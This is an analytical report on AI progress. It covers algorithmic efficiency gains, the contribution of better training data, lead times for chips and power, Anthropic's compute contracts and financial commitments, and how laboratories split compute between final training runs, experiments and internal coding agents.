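The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method an analyst uses for comparison. Suppose a laboratory had switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only enlarged its models each year. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs would have risen every year, although nobody there had invented anything. Steven Byrnes (2026) uses a similar case in *The Nature of LLM Algorithmic Progress (v2)* to argue that the standard estimates are misleading. Gundlach and colleagues give a numerical example in which a series of growing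 mixture-of-experts models gains 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to ordinary transformers, over which it keeps a constant twofold advantage.

Part of the measured progress in efficiency would end if compute stopped growing. Using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 with a 155-fold gain when compute is held at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. With compute held constant, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Even the slower rate is a generous guide to future progress, because almost all of the gain comes from one invention, the transformer.

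A freeze would therefore slow capability growth in two ways, by holding training compute constant and slowing efficiency gains. The second relation in the opening section leaves out the effect on efficiency, because it makes efficiency depend on experiment compute but not on the size of the final runs. Ho finds the same omission in the models researchers use to forecast AI-driven acceleration.

A laboratory without the compute for larger trials might also discard useful new methods, because a change that helps only in large runs can look useless in a small trial.

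However, past progress may be a poor guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing, because researchers have worked while compute grew rapidly and have had good reason to look for methods that suit the next, larger run. In a freeze, they could look for methods that work better at the existing scale. The correction to Kaplan and colleagues' advice fits this argument. Byrnes points out that the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and that researchers found it fairly soon after it began to matter. Forethought similarly says that growing compute unlocks new groups of methods, which become easier to find as their advantage over a well-tuned older method widens.

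This reply shows that the historical rate at fixed compute is not a ceiling, but it doesn't show how much researchers would find if they changed direction. Ho suspects that big gains at fixed compute are hard to find, since otherwise someone would have found them. Academic groups, for example, have long worked with small budgets and would benefit greatly from such methods. But Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more plausible explanation for this than scale-dependent methods.

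### Better data counted as better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency includes gains from both better networks and better training data, since both reduce the compute needed for a given result. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that data accounts for a large part of recent gains. His main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 despite what he calls a practically identical architecture and training setup. He attributes the difference mostly to larger datasets that are closer to the tasks people test, including synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He also cites spending on data from Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers that each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he could tell.

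Millidge acknowledged that he had no detailed evidence and proposed a test, which was to train old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute. Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* (2026). They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per model. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved scores as much as 12 times the compute would have, while updating the model recipe improved them as much as 3.7 times the compute would have.

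Updating both the data and the model gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44 times. Patel and Han conclude that data and model improvements mostly don't interact, because adding the two effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. The smaller joint gain suggests that this independence doesn't hold for compute savings, so multiplying separately measured gains is again risky.

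Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to architecture, but their study and Patel and Han's cover different periods and use different measures. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their experiment excludes the switch to transformers, the largest gain Gundlach and colleagues found. Both studies find modest savings from newer components within the transformer era. Gundlach and colleagues judged models by their loss on ordinary web text, which reflects little of the benefit from training material chosen to help a model answer questions or write code.

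Data's lead over model research could be smaller in frontier models. Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit most from careful data selection because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model may have to train on it many times. Patel and Han argue that the main value of model research was making very large runs stable and feasible, which no small experiment would reveal. But their experiment left out synthetic material and answers written by paid experts, both of which Millidge emphasises, so it could also understate data's contribution.

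If developers choose data to match the tests, a gain in benchmark efficiency may overstate the gain in other work. Ho makes only a small allowance for this because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks, though he doesn't know how to measure it.

### What the gains consist of

Byrnes combines these findings by dividing progress into five kinds. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, have probably saved less than a factor of ten in compute since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. Methods that let models handle long texts seem very important to him, but he can't quantify their effect. Fitting the training process to particular hardware can save a lot, but only until the chips are fully used. He counts better data as a separate kind. The remaining changes, such as training models to reason at length or to handle images,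 add new abilities more than they reduce the compute needed for existing ones.

This account conflicts with the 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so the share of its capacity in use drops from 60 to 40 per cent. If engineers then restore it to 60 per cent, they raise output by half but only return the company to its old utilisation. An analyst who counts this as an efficiency gain and also counts all the extra chips as compute will overstate the total gain.

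Byrnes acknowledges that he has no experience training language models, and he is guessing at what Amodei included. As a check, he offers nanochat, a small model built by former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a roughly 600-fold drop. Byrnes suggests that the drop might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware, and 8 from data.

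Excluding the hardware's contribution, the gain is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Byrnes chose the factors to match the total, so the exercise shows only that his account is possible. It also concerns a model of GPT-2's ability, which takes far less compute to train than a frontier model. Methods that save more compute at larger scales would save relatively little there.

### Dividing a year's gain

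The split of a year's progress between compute and efficiency varies widely across these estimates. With an ECI slope of 6.5, a fivefold increase in training compute adds 10.5 points, as before, and a threefold gain in efficiency adds 7.1 (6.5 × ln 3). The table combines the fivefold increase in compute with each efficiency estimate.

| Efficiency gain per year | Points from efficiency | Total points | Efficiency's share |
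|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.1 | 17.6 | 41% |
| 3.5 times | 8.1 | 18.6 | 44% |
| 6 times | 11.6 | 22.1 | 53% |
| 10 times | 15.0 | 25.4 | 59% |

All these totals are well above the trend of 14 points a year given in the previous section. They also exceed the latest gain of about 14.8 points a year. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, which is 16 points above GPT-5, released about thirteen months earlier. At tenfold efficiency, better methods alone would account for the whole observed gain.

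One likely reason is the weakness already noted in the slope, which probably includes some efficiency gains because larger runs tend to be newer. In the extreme case, compute and efficiency rise in step across all the models. The fitted slope *b* then exceeds the true return to effective compute *s*:

$$b = s\left(1 + \frac{\ln a}{\ln c}\right)$$

Here *a* is the yearly growth factor of efficiency and *c* that of training compute. With *b* at 6.5, *c* at 5 and *a* at 3, the true slope is about 3.9. Compute then contributes 6.2 points and efficiency 4.2. Together they make up the 10.5 points that the simple calculation attributed to compute alone, so adding another 7.1 points for efficiency would count it twice. If *a* is 10, the true slope is about 2.7, and the 10.5 points divide into 4.3 for compute and 6.2 for efficiency.

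The slope probably includes some efficiency gains but not all of them, because developers release models of different sizes at around the same time. With a threefold efficiency gain, the yearly total should lie between 10.5 and 17.6 points, and with a tenfold gain, between 10.5 and 25.4. The observed 14 to 15 points fit both ranges, so we can't tell from the ECI trend which efficiency estimate is right. Compute may also have grown less than fivefold in the past year, which would lower the totals.

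Even if the slope were exact, the table would understate the effect of a compute freeze, because some of the points in the efficiency column come from scale-dependent methods and require compute to keep growing. In the first row, compute contributes 59 per cent of the year's gain. If a freeze slowed efficiency to one doubling every 13 months, as in Forethought's comparison, efficiency would grow about 1.9-fold a year and add 4.2 points instead of 7.1, so the freeze would remove 76 per cent of the gain.

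## How long it takes to obtain compute

Compute growth drives much of the yearly gain in capability, but a laboratory can't add compute quickly. In its IPO filing, Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The wait depends on the slowest of several supply chains, which at present is usually electricity.

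### From the wafer to the power supply

To make AI chips, a factory builds circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A packaging plant then mounts each processor next to stacks of fast memory, and a server maker adds networking, power supply and cooling. Rabobank's *Supply chain constraints are curbing US data center development* (2026) describes these plants as highly specialised, with little spare capacity. Many of the products also share inputs and suppliers, so a shortage of one can worsen shortages of others. By 2026 the shortage had reached ordinary hard drives. *The AI Cost Stack*, by the venture investor Tunguz, reports that Western Digital and Seagate had sold their entire year's output of the large drives that data centres use.

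One contract gives a rough idea of how long the whole chip supply chain takes. Anthropic signed with the chip maker AMD in July 2026 and expects the first capacity in 2027, a wait of six to seventeen months. The full wait is longer if AMD booked factory time before signing, as it may have. The Information also reports delays after delivery, in installing water cooling and in getting new chips to run.

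Building the data centre takes longer. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 years for a site of about a gigawatt, and the Monarch campus in West Virginia fits that estimate. Its first developer announced it in January 2026, the British cloud company Nscale bought it two months later, and the first phase should open at the end of 2027, according to ITPro. Anthropic reportedly agreed to rent part of the site in August 2026, so it would wait about sixteen months. A customer's lead time can therefore be much shorter than the project's if someone else started building before the customer signed.

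Power equipment has the longest waits. The transformers that raise a generator's output to the voltage of transmission lines take nearly three years on average, according to Tunguz. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, two of the main makers of gas turbines, have sold all their production through 2029, so a buyer who ordered in November 2026 would wait more than three years. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* reports an even longer wait for a large new generator order.

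| Link | Approximate wait from order, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips, from wafer to working server | 6 to 17 months, from one contract |
| Gigawatt-scale building | 2.1 years |
| Generator transformers | Nearly 3 years |
| Large gas turbines | More than 3 years |
| Large gas generators | Up to 6 years |

These waits overlap, so a developer who orders everything on the same day waits about as long as the longest one, plus the time to install and test the chips. If power takes three years and chips take one, faster chip production won't open that site any sooner. Chips can still be scarce when their lead time is short, because a factory can deliver each order within a year and still make too few for all the buildings ready to receive them.

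### Getting power sooner

In late September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for gas-fired generators totaling 1.7 gigawatts. OnePWR Solutions, a Texas equipment supplier, had ordered them from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed more financing. Anthropic took over the orders without buying the company. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that the price also covers the engineering and construction needed to install the generators, which should become available within two years. That would be up to about four years after OnePWR ordered them.

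The generators cost $2 million per megawatt, paid once. Renting a megawatt of computing from Nscale costs about $16 million a year, so the generators cost about as much as six weeks of the computing they could power. At a wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour, a year of continuous electricity costs $438,000 per megawatt, less than 3 per cent of Nscale's price. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an energy analyst's estimate that a commercial AI data centre could pay more than $5,600 per megawatt-hour and still earn a return. Developers can easily afford to pay more for power, but paying more doesn't speed up turbine deliveries.

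The OnePWR deal probably adds less to the industry's power supply than to Anthropic's. If another buyer would have taken the orders, the deal only changed who gets the generators, but it may have kept 1.7 gigawatts on schedule if the orders would otherwise have lapsed for lack of money. Rules allow on-site generation only in some places, and Anthropic warned investors that data centres that rely on gas will compete for the same fuel and pipeline capacity.

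Other developers save time by reusing old connections to the grid. Bitcoin miners such as Hut 8, TeraWulf and Riot Platforms hold rights to grid power, some of them at former aluminium smelters and failed hydrogen projects. They can now earn more by hosting AI chips than by leaving those rights unused. Parekh also reports that Vertiv, an equipment maker, sells prefabricated units that combine power, batteries, cooling and fire protection, and that its chief executive says they halve typical installation time. That is a supplier's claim about installation alone, and faster installation won't shorten the whole project if the site is still waiting for electricity.

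A data centre may also connect to the grid sooner if its operator agrees to switch off for a few hours a year, when demand is highest. Utilities have to build for those peaks, so a customer that draws no power during them requires less new equipment. The arrangement suits AI training better than many industrial processes, or than serving a model to customers, because engineers can save a training run's state and resume it later.

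### Permission to build

Planning rules and local opposition can hold up a project even after its developer has secured equipment. At Monarch, residents have complained that construction damaged streets and caused flooding, and according to one report, 60 per cent of nearby homeowners had sold and moved. The campus will generate its own electricity from gas, so it shouldn't raise local power prices, but environmental groups object to its emissions. Going off the grid removes one source of delay but leaves others and may create new ones.

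Opposition to data centres has also become a national political issue in the United States. Infobae's *A seis días de salir a bolsa* (2026) cites an assessment by Yahoo Finance that it influenced the November midterm elections. In June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity transmission between states, ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* describes the orders as part of a wider dispute over who should pay for new transmission lines and power stations.

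Anthropic promised in February 2026 to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, to bring new power generation online, and to cut its electricity use at peak times. The promise addresses the complaint that households will subsidise AI companies, though Anthropic is still working out how to apply it to capacity it leases in existing data centres. Payment can't settle disputes over noise, water or land in the same way, and developers can't easily predict how long those will take to resolve.

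### What a compute contract covers

Most laboratories rent much of their compute. Contracts typically reserve capacity for several years, and the larger ones set a minimum payment. Anthropic has promised Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, an average of almost $16 billion a year. If it uses less than the minimum, it must pay the difference, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Its agreement with Amazon has similar terms. In the draft filing behind that article, about 80 per cent of Anthropic's planned spending either could not be cancelled or was payable whether or not it used the capacity.

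The supplier usually owns the chips. For example, SpaceX owns the Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) that it rents to Anthropic. Broadcom supplies Google-designed chips, called TPUs, through a separate company. In a $63 billion deal announced in October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance this new company, which buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 per cent of the outstanding debt, Broadcom covers the shortfall. Broadcom therefore carries part of the risk that nobody else will want the chips, and UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* puts its greatest possible loss at about $43 billion.

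Contracts also split the financial risk of delay between buyer and supplier. Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, and Anthropic can leave if Nscale misses certain targets. Lambda, another cloud company, has a contract worth about $41.3 billion, but either side can end $34.9 billion of it, about 85 per cent, if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on a building in time. These clauses protect Anthropic from paying for an empty site, but a delay would still leave it without the compute it expected.

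Analysts' estimates for a Hut 8 campus in Louisiana suggest how much that lost time could cost. The site will draw 330 megawatts to provide 245 megawatts of usable compute from the second quarter of 2027. Parekh reports that opening it a month early could bring Anthropic at least $1.3 billion in revenue, for about $200 million in chip rent, if all its compute served customers. Anthropic's average results imply a similar figure. In the first half of 2026, it had $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar spent. At that rate, $200 million would bring in about $1.37 billion. The gain could be smaller, because additional customers might pay less than average.

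### What a megawatt costs

The price per megawatt-year makes contracts of different lengths easier to compare. Nscale's contract, at up to $44.6 billion for 460 megawatts over six years, comes to

$$\frac{\$44.6\text{ billion}}{460 \times 6} \approx \$16\text{ million per megawatt-year}$$

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* and other analyses have used suppliers' disclosures to fill in details that laboratories leave out. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) gives about the same rate for Lambda as for Nscale. At that rate, Lambda's contract would cover about 430 megawatts from around 2028 if its term is also six years. The SpaceX figures in the table come from PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) and describe the first agreement.

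| | Nscale | Lambda | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | August 2026 | By early September 2026 | May 2026 |
| Starts | Late 2027 | About 2028 (estimate) | 2026, at existing sites |
| Size | About 460 MW | About 430 MW (estimate) | Over 220,000 GPUs, about 300 MW |
| Price | Up to $44.6 billion | About $41.3 billion | $1.25 billion a month |
| Term | Six years | Into 2034 | To May 2029 |
| Price per megawatt-year | About $16 million | About $16 million | Up to $50 million |

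The comparison that puts the SpaceX rate at three times the others is unreliable. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power* says the monthly payment covers two data centres, while the 300 megawatts seem to describe only the first, Colossus 1. If so, the true price per megawatt is lower. Some premium would still make sense, because SpaceX had working chips in May 2026 and Nscale's won't start until late 2027. Anthropic acknowledges that compute it buys at short notice usually costs more per unit.

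Figures in megawatts can mislead because they may include cooling and other overheads, which take about a quarter of the power at the Louisiana campus. If Nscale's 460 megawatts included a similar share, a megawatt of usable compute would cost about $22 million a year instead of $16 million.

Stargate, OpenAI's largest project, is a $500 billion infrastructure plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. The total is a joint construction budget, so it can't be compared directly with a rental price. OpenAI also rents compute on a large scale. Cape Fear Advisors cite leaked accounts in which payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, made up close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025.

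Most of the price of compute is for chips. 22V Research estimates that a powered shell, a building with electricity but no computers, costs about $2 million per megawatt-year, an eighth of Nscale's price. Anthropic therefore reserves buildings early and leases chips for them later, when it knows more about its needs, a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct. If the chips take a year and the building takes two or three, the company can put off deciding on most of the spending without delaying the opening. It still risks paying for an empty building, and the strategy works only if chips are available when it orders them.

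### Ordering before demand is known

Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so AI companies must order compute before they know whether they will have the revenue to pay for it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) was then about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic would have had to order compute for that demand almost at once. But if revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach only $250 billion. Amodei said a company that had bought $1 trillion of compute a year would go bankrupt even with $800 billion in revenue.

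Within months, Anthropic had the opposite problem. In May, Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth in 2026 but was growing fast enough to be 80 times as large by the end of the year. Its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April, according to Deccan Herald's *Anthropic's CEO says it could grow by 80 times this year*. Service became slower and less reliable at busy times. Anthropic responded by renting all of Colossus 1, and raised usage limits for some subscribers to its coding tool. By October it had expanded its agreements with SpaceX to as much as $120.5 billion, and would pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the compute was delivered.

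The spring pace didn't last. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026) reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October. It would have been about $61 billion at the planned tenfold growth rate and about $347 billion at the 80-fold rate. The original plan was too low, but a compute order based on the spring figures would have been much further off. Revenue is an imperfect guide to demand here, because Anthropic might have sold more with more compute.

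A standard inventory calculation helps explain how much a company should order. Suppose that each unit of compute costs $1 under a long contract, has no value if demand falls short, and is worth *v* dollars if demand exceeds the order. To maximise its expected profit, the company should order the amount *Q* at which

$$P(\text{demand} > Q) = \frac{1}{v}$$

If a shortage means turning customers away, each extra dollar of compute would have earned about $6.80, based on Anthropic's recent average. The company should then order more than it expects to need, accepting only a 15 per cent chance of a shortage. But if it can rent extra compute at short notice for, say, 50 per cent above the contract price, each extra dollar of compute ordered in advance saves only $1.50 in rental costs. It should then accept a two-in-three chance of a shortage and rent the extra compute when needed.

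Amodei describes a policy closer to the second case. According to Asianet Newsable's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic Hopes To Achieve Investment-Grade Rating, Use Debt Financing*, he told CNBC in November that Anthropic tries to "err on the low side and buy more on the spot market", where customers rent capacity at short notice. The risk of bankruptcy, which the calculation leaves out because it counts only average profit, is another reason to order less. But a laboratory can use surplus compute for research, which is a reason to order more.

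Relying on the spot market works only if somebody has compute to spare. Colossus 1 was available in May 2026, but a surge in demand for AI is likely to reach every laboratory at once, and if they all rely on the spot market, none will have ordered the capacity to meet it. Flexible contracts also let the supplier withdraw. Once the initial periods of the SpaceX agreements end in early 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceX, whose xAI division competes with Anthropic, can end them with 90 days' notice.

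Anthropic's total compute commitments had reached $900.9 billion by November 2026, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. It held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so one disappointing year probably wouldn't ruin it. The larger risk comes later, because about $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That averages more than $100 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic currently earns, even though the company says it orders on the low side.

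### Chip supply and the growth of training runs

However well a laboratory predicts its demand, it can buy only the chips that factories produce. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. The gap is fairly new, since quarterly sales of computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total computing power ever sold would grow at the same rate, and 60 per cent of it would be less than a year old.

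If training compute grows fivefold a year and the total supply 2.5-fold, the share of the world's compute that the largest run needs doubles every year. For runs of the same length, the time until that share rises from *s*<sub>0</sub> to a limit *s*<sub>max</sub> is

$$t = \frac{\ln(s_{\max}/s_0)}{\ln(5/2.5)}$$

As an illustration, a run that starts at 2 per cent of the world's AI compute would reach 20 per cent in 3.3 years. A developer can postpone the limit by training for longer or using its chips more fully, but a run can't last for years without delaying the model, and utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent. Several laboratories also want to train large models at the same time, and all need compute to serve customers and run experiments. Unless chip production speeds up, growth in training compute will have to slow towards 2.5-fold a year well before one run could occupy every chip.

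The largest data centres are growing at a similar pace to the chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest now known, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be about 2.5 times as much in fourteen months. Laboratories can spread a training run over several sites, so the size of any one site limits them less, but those sites still draw on the same supply of chips.

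More money would help only if producers could expand. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023, so increasing computing power 2.5-fold a year requires spending on chips to rise by about two thirds a year. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Buyers with money are already waiting for sold-out turbines and transformers, which supports that view.

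One laboratory's compute can grow faster than the industry's for a while if the laboratory takes a larger share of the supply. Parekh cites an industry newsletter that estimates Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts for 2025 and projects 5 gigawatts for 2026, 9.5 for 2027 and more than 15 for 2028. The yearly growth factor falls from 3.6 to 1.9 and then to about 1.6. Computing power should grow somewhat faster than capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt, and Anthropic can still sign contracts that add capacity for 2028. But its capacity already seems unlikely to grow as fast again as in 2026.

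Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects the two companies to keep outbidding everyone else because they earn more from each chip. Amodei's figures make a majority share look difficult to reach. He guessed that the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, 30 to 40 in 2027 and perhaps 100 in 2028. Anthropic's 15 gigawatts would be about a tenth of the three-year total, so it would have to secure several times as much, or the industry would have to build far less than he expects.

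## How laboratories divide the compute they have

A laboratory's managers have to divide its chips among customers, final training runs, experiments and, more recently, the laboratory's own coding agents.

### OpenAI's spending in 2024

The best-known public breakdown is Josh You's estimate for Epoch AI, published in October 2025. It starts from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which put that year's spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for inference. The documents also listed $1 billion for research compute, but this was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and doubled it to $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch combined them into $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

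Epoch then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a range of $130 million to $1.19 billion. For most other models, Epoch estimated training compute in FLOP and converted it to dollars. The central estimate for all the final runs was about $480 million, or 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending.

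The exact share that went to final runs is uncertain. It would be 12 per cent if the $1 billion covered all the year's research compute, and 8 per cent if OpenAI spread the cost over three years. The investor documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. But even the highest figure for GPT-4.5 is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so final runs almost certainly took a minority of the money.

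OpenAI spent 7 per cent of its compute budget on final training runs, about two thirds on other R&D, and about a quarter on serving customers (inference). The total excludes what Microsoft probably spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

The two thirds covers experiments and other jobs, such as generating synthetic data. The split may have changed since. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly seven times the 2024 total. More recently, Anthropic's IPO filing showed that most of the company's compute also goes to R&D.

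### Similar shares at other developers

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those figures with the estimated cost of the companies' released models. They converted training compute into dollars with the formula

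$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{P \times u \times 3600} \times p$$

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP, *P* is a chip's peak speed in operations per second, *u* is the fraction of that speed it achieves, and *p* is the price of a chip-hour. For example, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, at 25 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million.

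Two studies of open models used the developers' own records rather than inferring spending from company accounts. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counted the chip-hours used to develop Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 3,534 training runs for Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai.

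| Developer | What the study counts | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion of R&D compute | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million of R&D compute | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million of R&D compute | 22.6% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | 8.34 million chip-hours | 17.8% |
| Kyutai, Moshi | Chip-hours in training logs | Under 4% |

The agreement is encouraging because the developers and methods differ so much, but the shares aren't strictly comparable. For instance, the Olmo figure leaves out about 4.9 million hours of synthetic data generation on a different type of chip.

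MiniMax's higher share might mean that a follower can skip experiments by copying what worked for the leaders. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its models. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models' training costs, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent.

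Shares of spending also overstate the share of operations that goes into experiments, because chips sit idle more often during research, while jobs fail or engineers look for bugs. If final runs took 10 per cent of spending and experiments used their chips half as fully, final runs would account for about 18 per cent of the operations. Lower utilisation means fewer operations per dollar, so counting operations instead of spending must narrow the gap between development and final runs, not widen it as Morrison and colleagues conclude.

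### Why experiments cost so much

Most of the compute goes to trying designs that developers later discard or change. In the Moshi logs, designing and tuning the model took 71 per cent of compute, debugging and unusable runs took almost 14 per cent, and safety analyses and ablations took another 11 per cent. Better engineering could reduce the 14 per cent, but much of the 71 per cent was used because developers don't know in advance which design will work.

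Developing a new kind of model takes more compute relative to its final training run. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that developing Moshi's fairly standard language model used about 6.5 times as much compute in total as its final run. The main speech model, which took a new approach, used about 40 times as much in total as its final run.

A few large runs use most of the compute. At Kyutai, 13 per cent of runs used 89 per cent of it, averaging over 50 times as much compute per run as the rest. For example, a laboratory might test 200 ideas, each at 0.1 per cent of the compute of its final run, then retest 40 of them at 1 per cent, 10 at 10 per cent and 3 at 50 per cent. Together, these trials would use 3.1 times as much compute as the final run, which would account for 24 per cent of the total. The 13 largest trials would use about 80 per cent of the compute spent on trials.

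The laboratory can't simply skip those 13, because some effects appear only at large scale. Larger trials can also prevent a wasted final run. If a trial uses a tenth as much compute as the final run and would reliably reveal a flaw that ruins it, the trial is worth running whenever the chance of such a flaw is above 10 per cent. Denain and Wu expect these trials to require the most compute at the frontier, where no competitor has already shown which ideas work at scale.

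Longer training pipelines require more compute for development. Morrison and colleagues put development at 82 per cent of compute for Olmo 3, compared with about 50 per cent for earlier models whose development centred on pre-training. Olmo 3 has at least six stages that need their own experiments. Development took 68.5 per cent of the compute used for pre-training, where the final run is huge, but 91 to 93 per cent for RL and 97.5 per cent for mid-training, a stage that uses selected data after the main pre-training run. A developer that adds stages will probably use a smaller share of its compute for final runs, even if its researchers choose experiments just as well as before.

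### Coding agents take a growing share

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting share, which must have been 1 per cent or less because the final share can't exceed 100 per cent. A rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would have little effect on the compute left for experiments, but a rise from 0.3 to 30 per cent would reduce it considerably.

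Over the same six months, internal use of agents, measured in tokens, grew about 22-fold. If both figures covered the same work and total research compute didn't shrink, compute per token must have grown at least 4.5-fold, perhaps because staff moved to larger models. The token count may also include departments such as sales and finance, where use could have grown more slowly than in research.

Spending per researcher gives a rough check on the share of compute that agents use. According to OpenAI, by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Willison (2026), describing OpenAI's chart, puts the median near zero in February and at about $150 in June. If the August average was $2,000 a day, a thousand researchers would use about $500 million of inference over 250 working days, or 1 per cent of OpenAI's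 compute budget for 2026. The cost to OpenAI would be lower if customer prices include a profit, but the number of researchers could be higher. This suggests that agents still used a small part of the company's total compute, though a larger share of its research compute.

Agents can also save compute. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) credits the model with rewriting low-level chip software and helping to cut the cost of serving customers by 20 per cent, though this is the company's account of its own product. If serving customers takes a quarter of all compute, as it did in 2024, that saving frees about 5 per cent of the total, which could run many internal agents.

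The freed chips may soon be used for more experiments. GPT-5.6 also designed and ran hundreds of experiments to improve a small helper model that speeds up its answers. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, although the compute available to its research staff had also grown considerably. Agents therefore use compute to write the code, and running the experiments takes more. Cunningham and colleagues list the division of R&D spending among people, data, experiments and inference as one of the biggest unknowns that laboratories could resolve by publishing figures.

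### Who waits when chips are short

OpenAI says demand for its models is growing faster than capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a similar finding from May 2026 for the whole industry. Laboratories rarely explain who gets priority in a shortage, so outsiders have to infer it from prices and behaviour.

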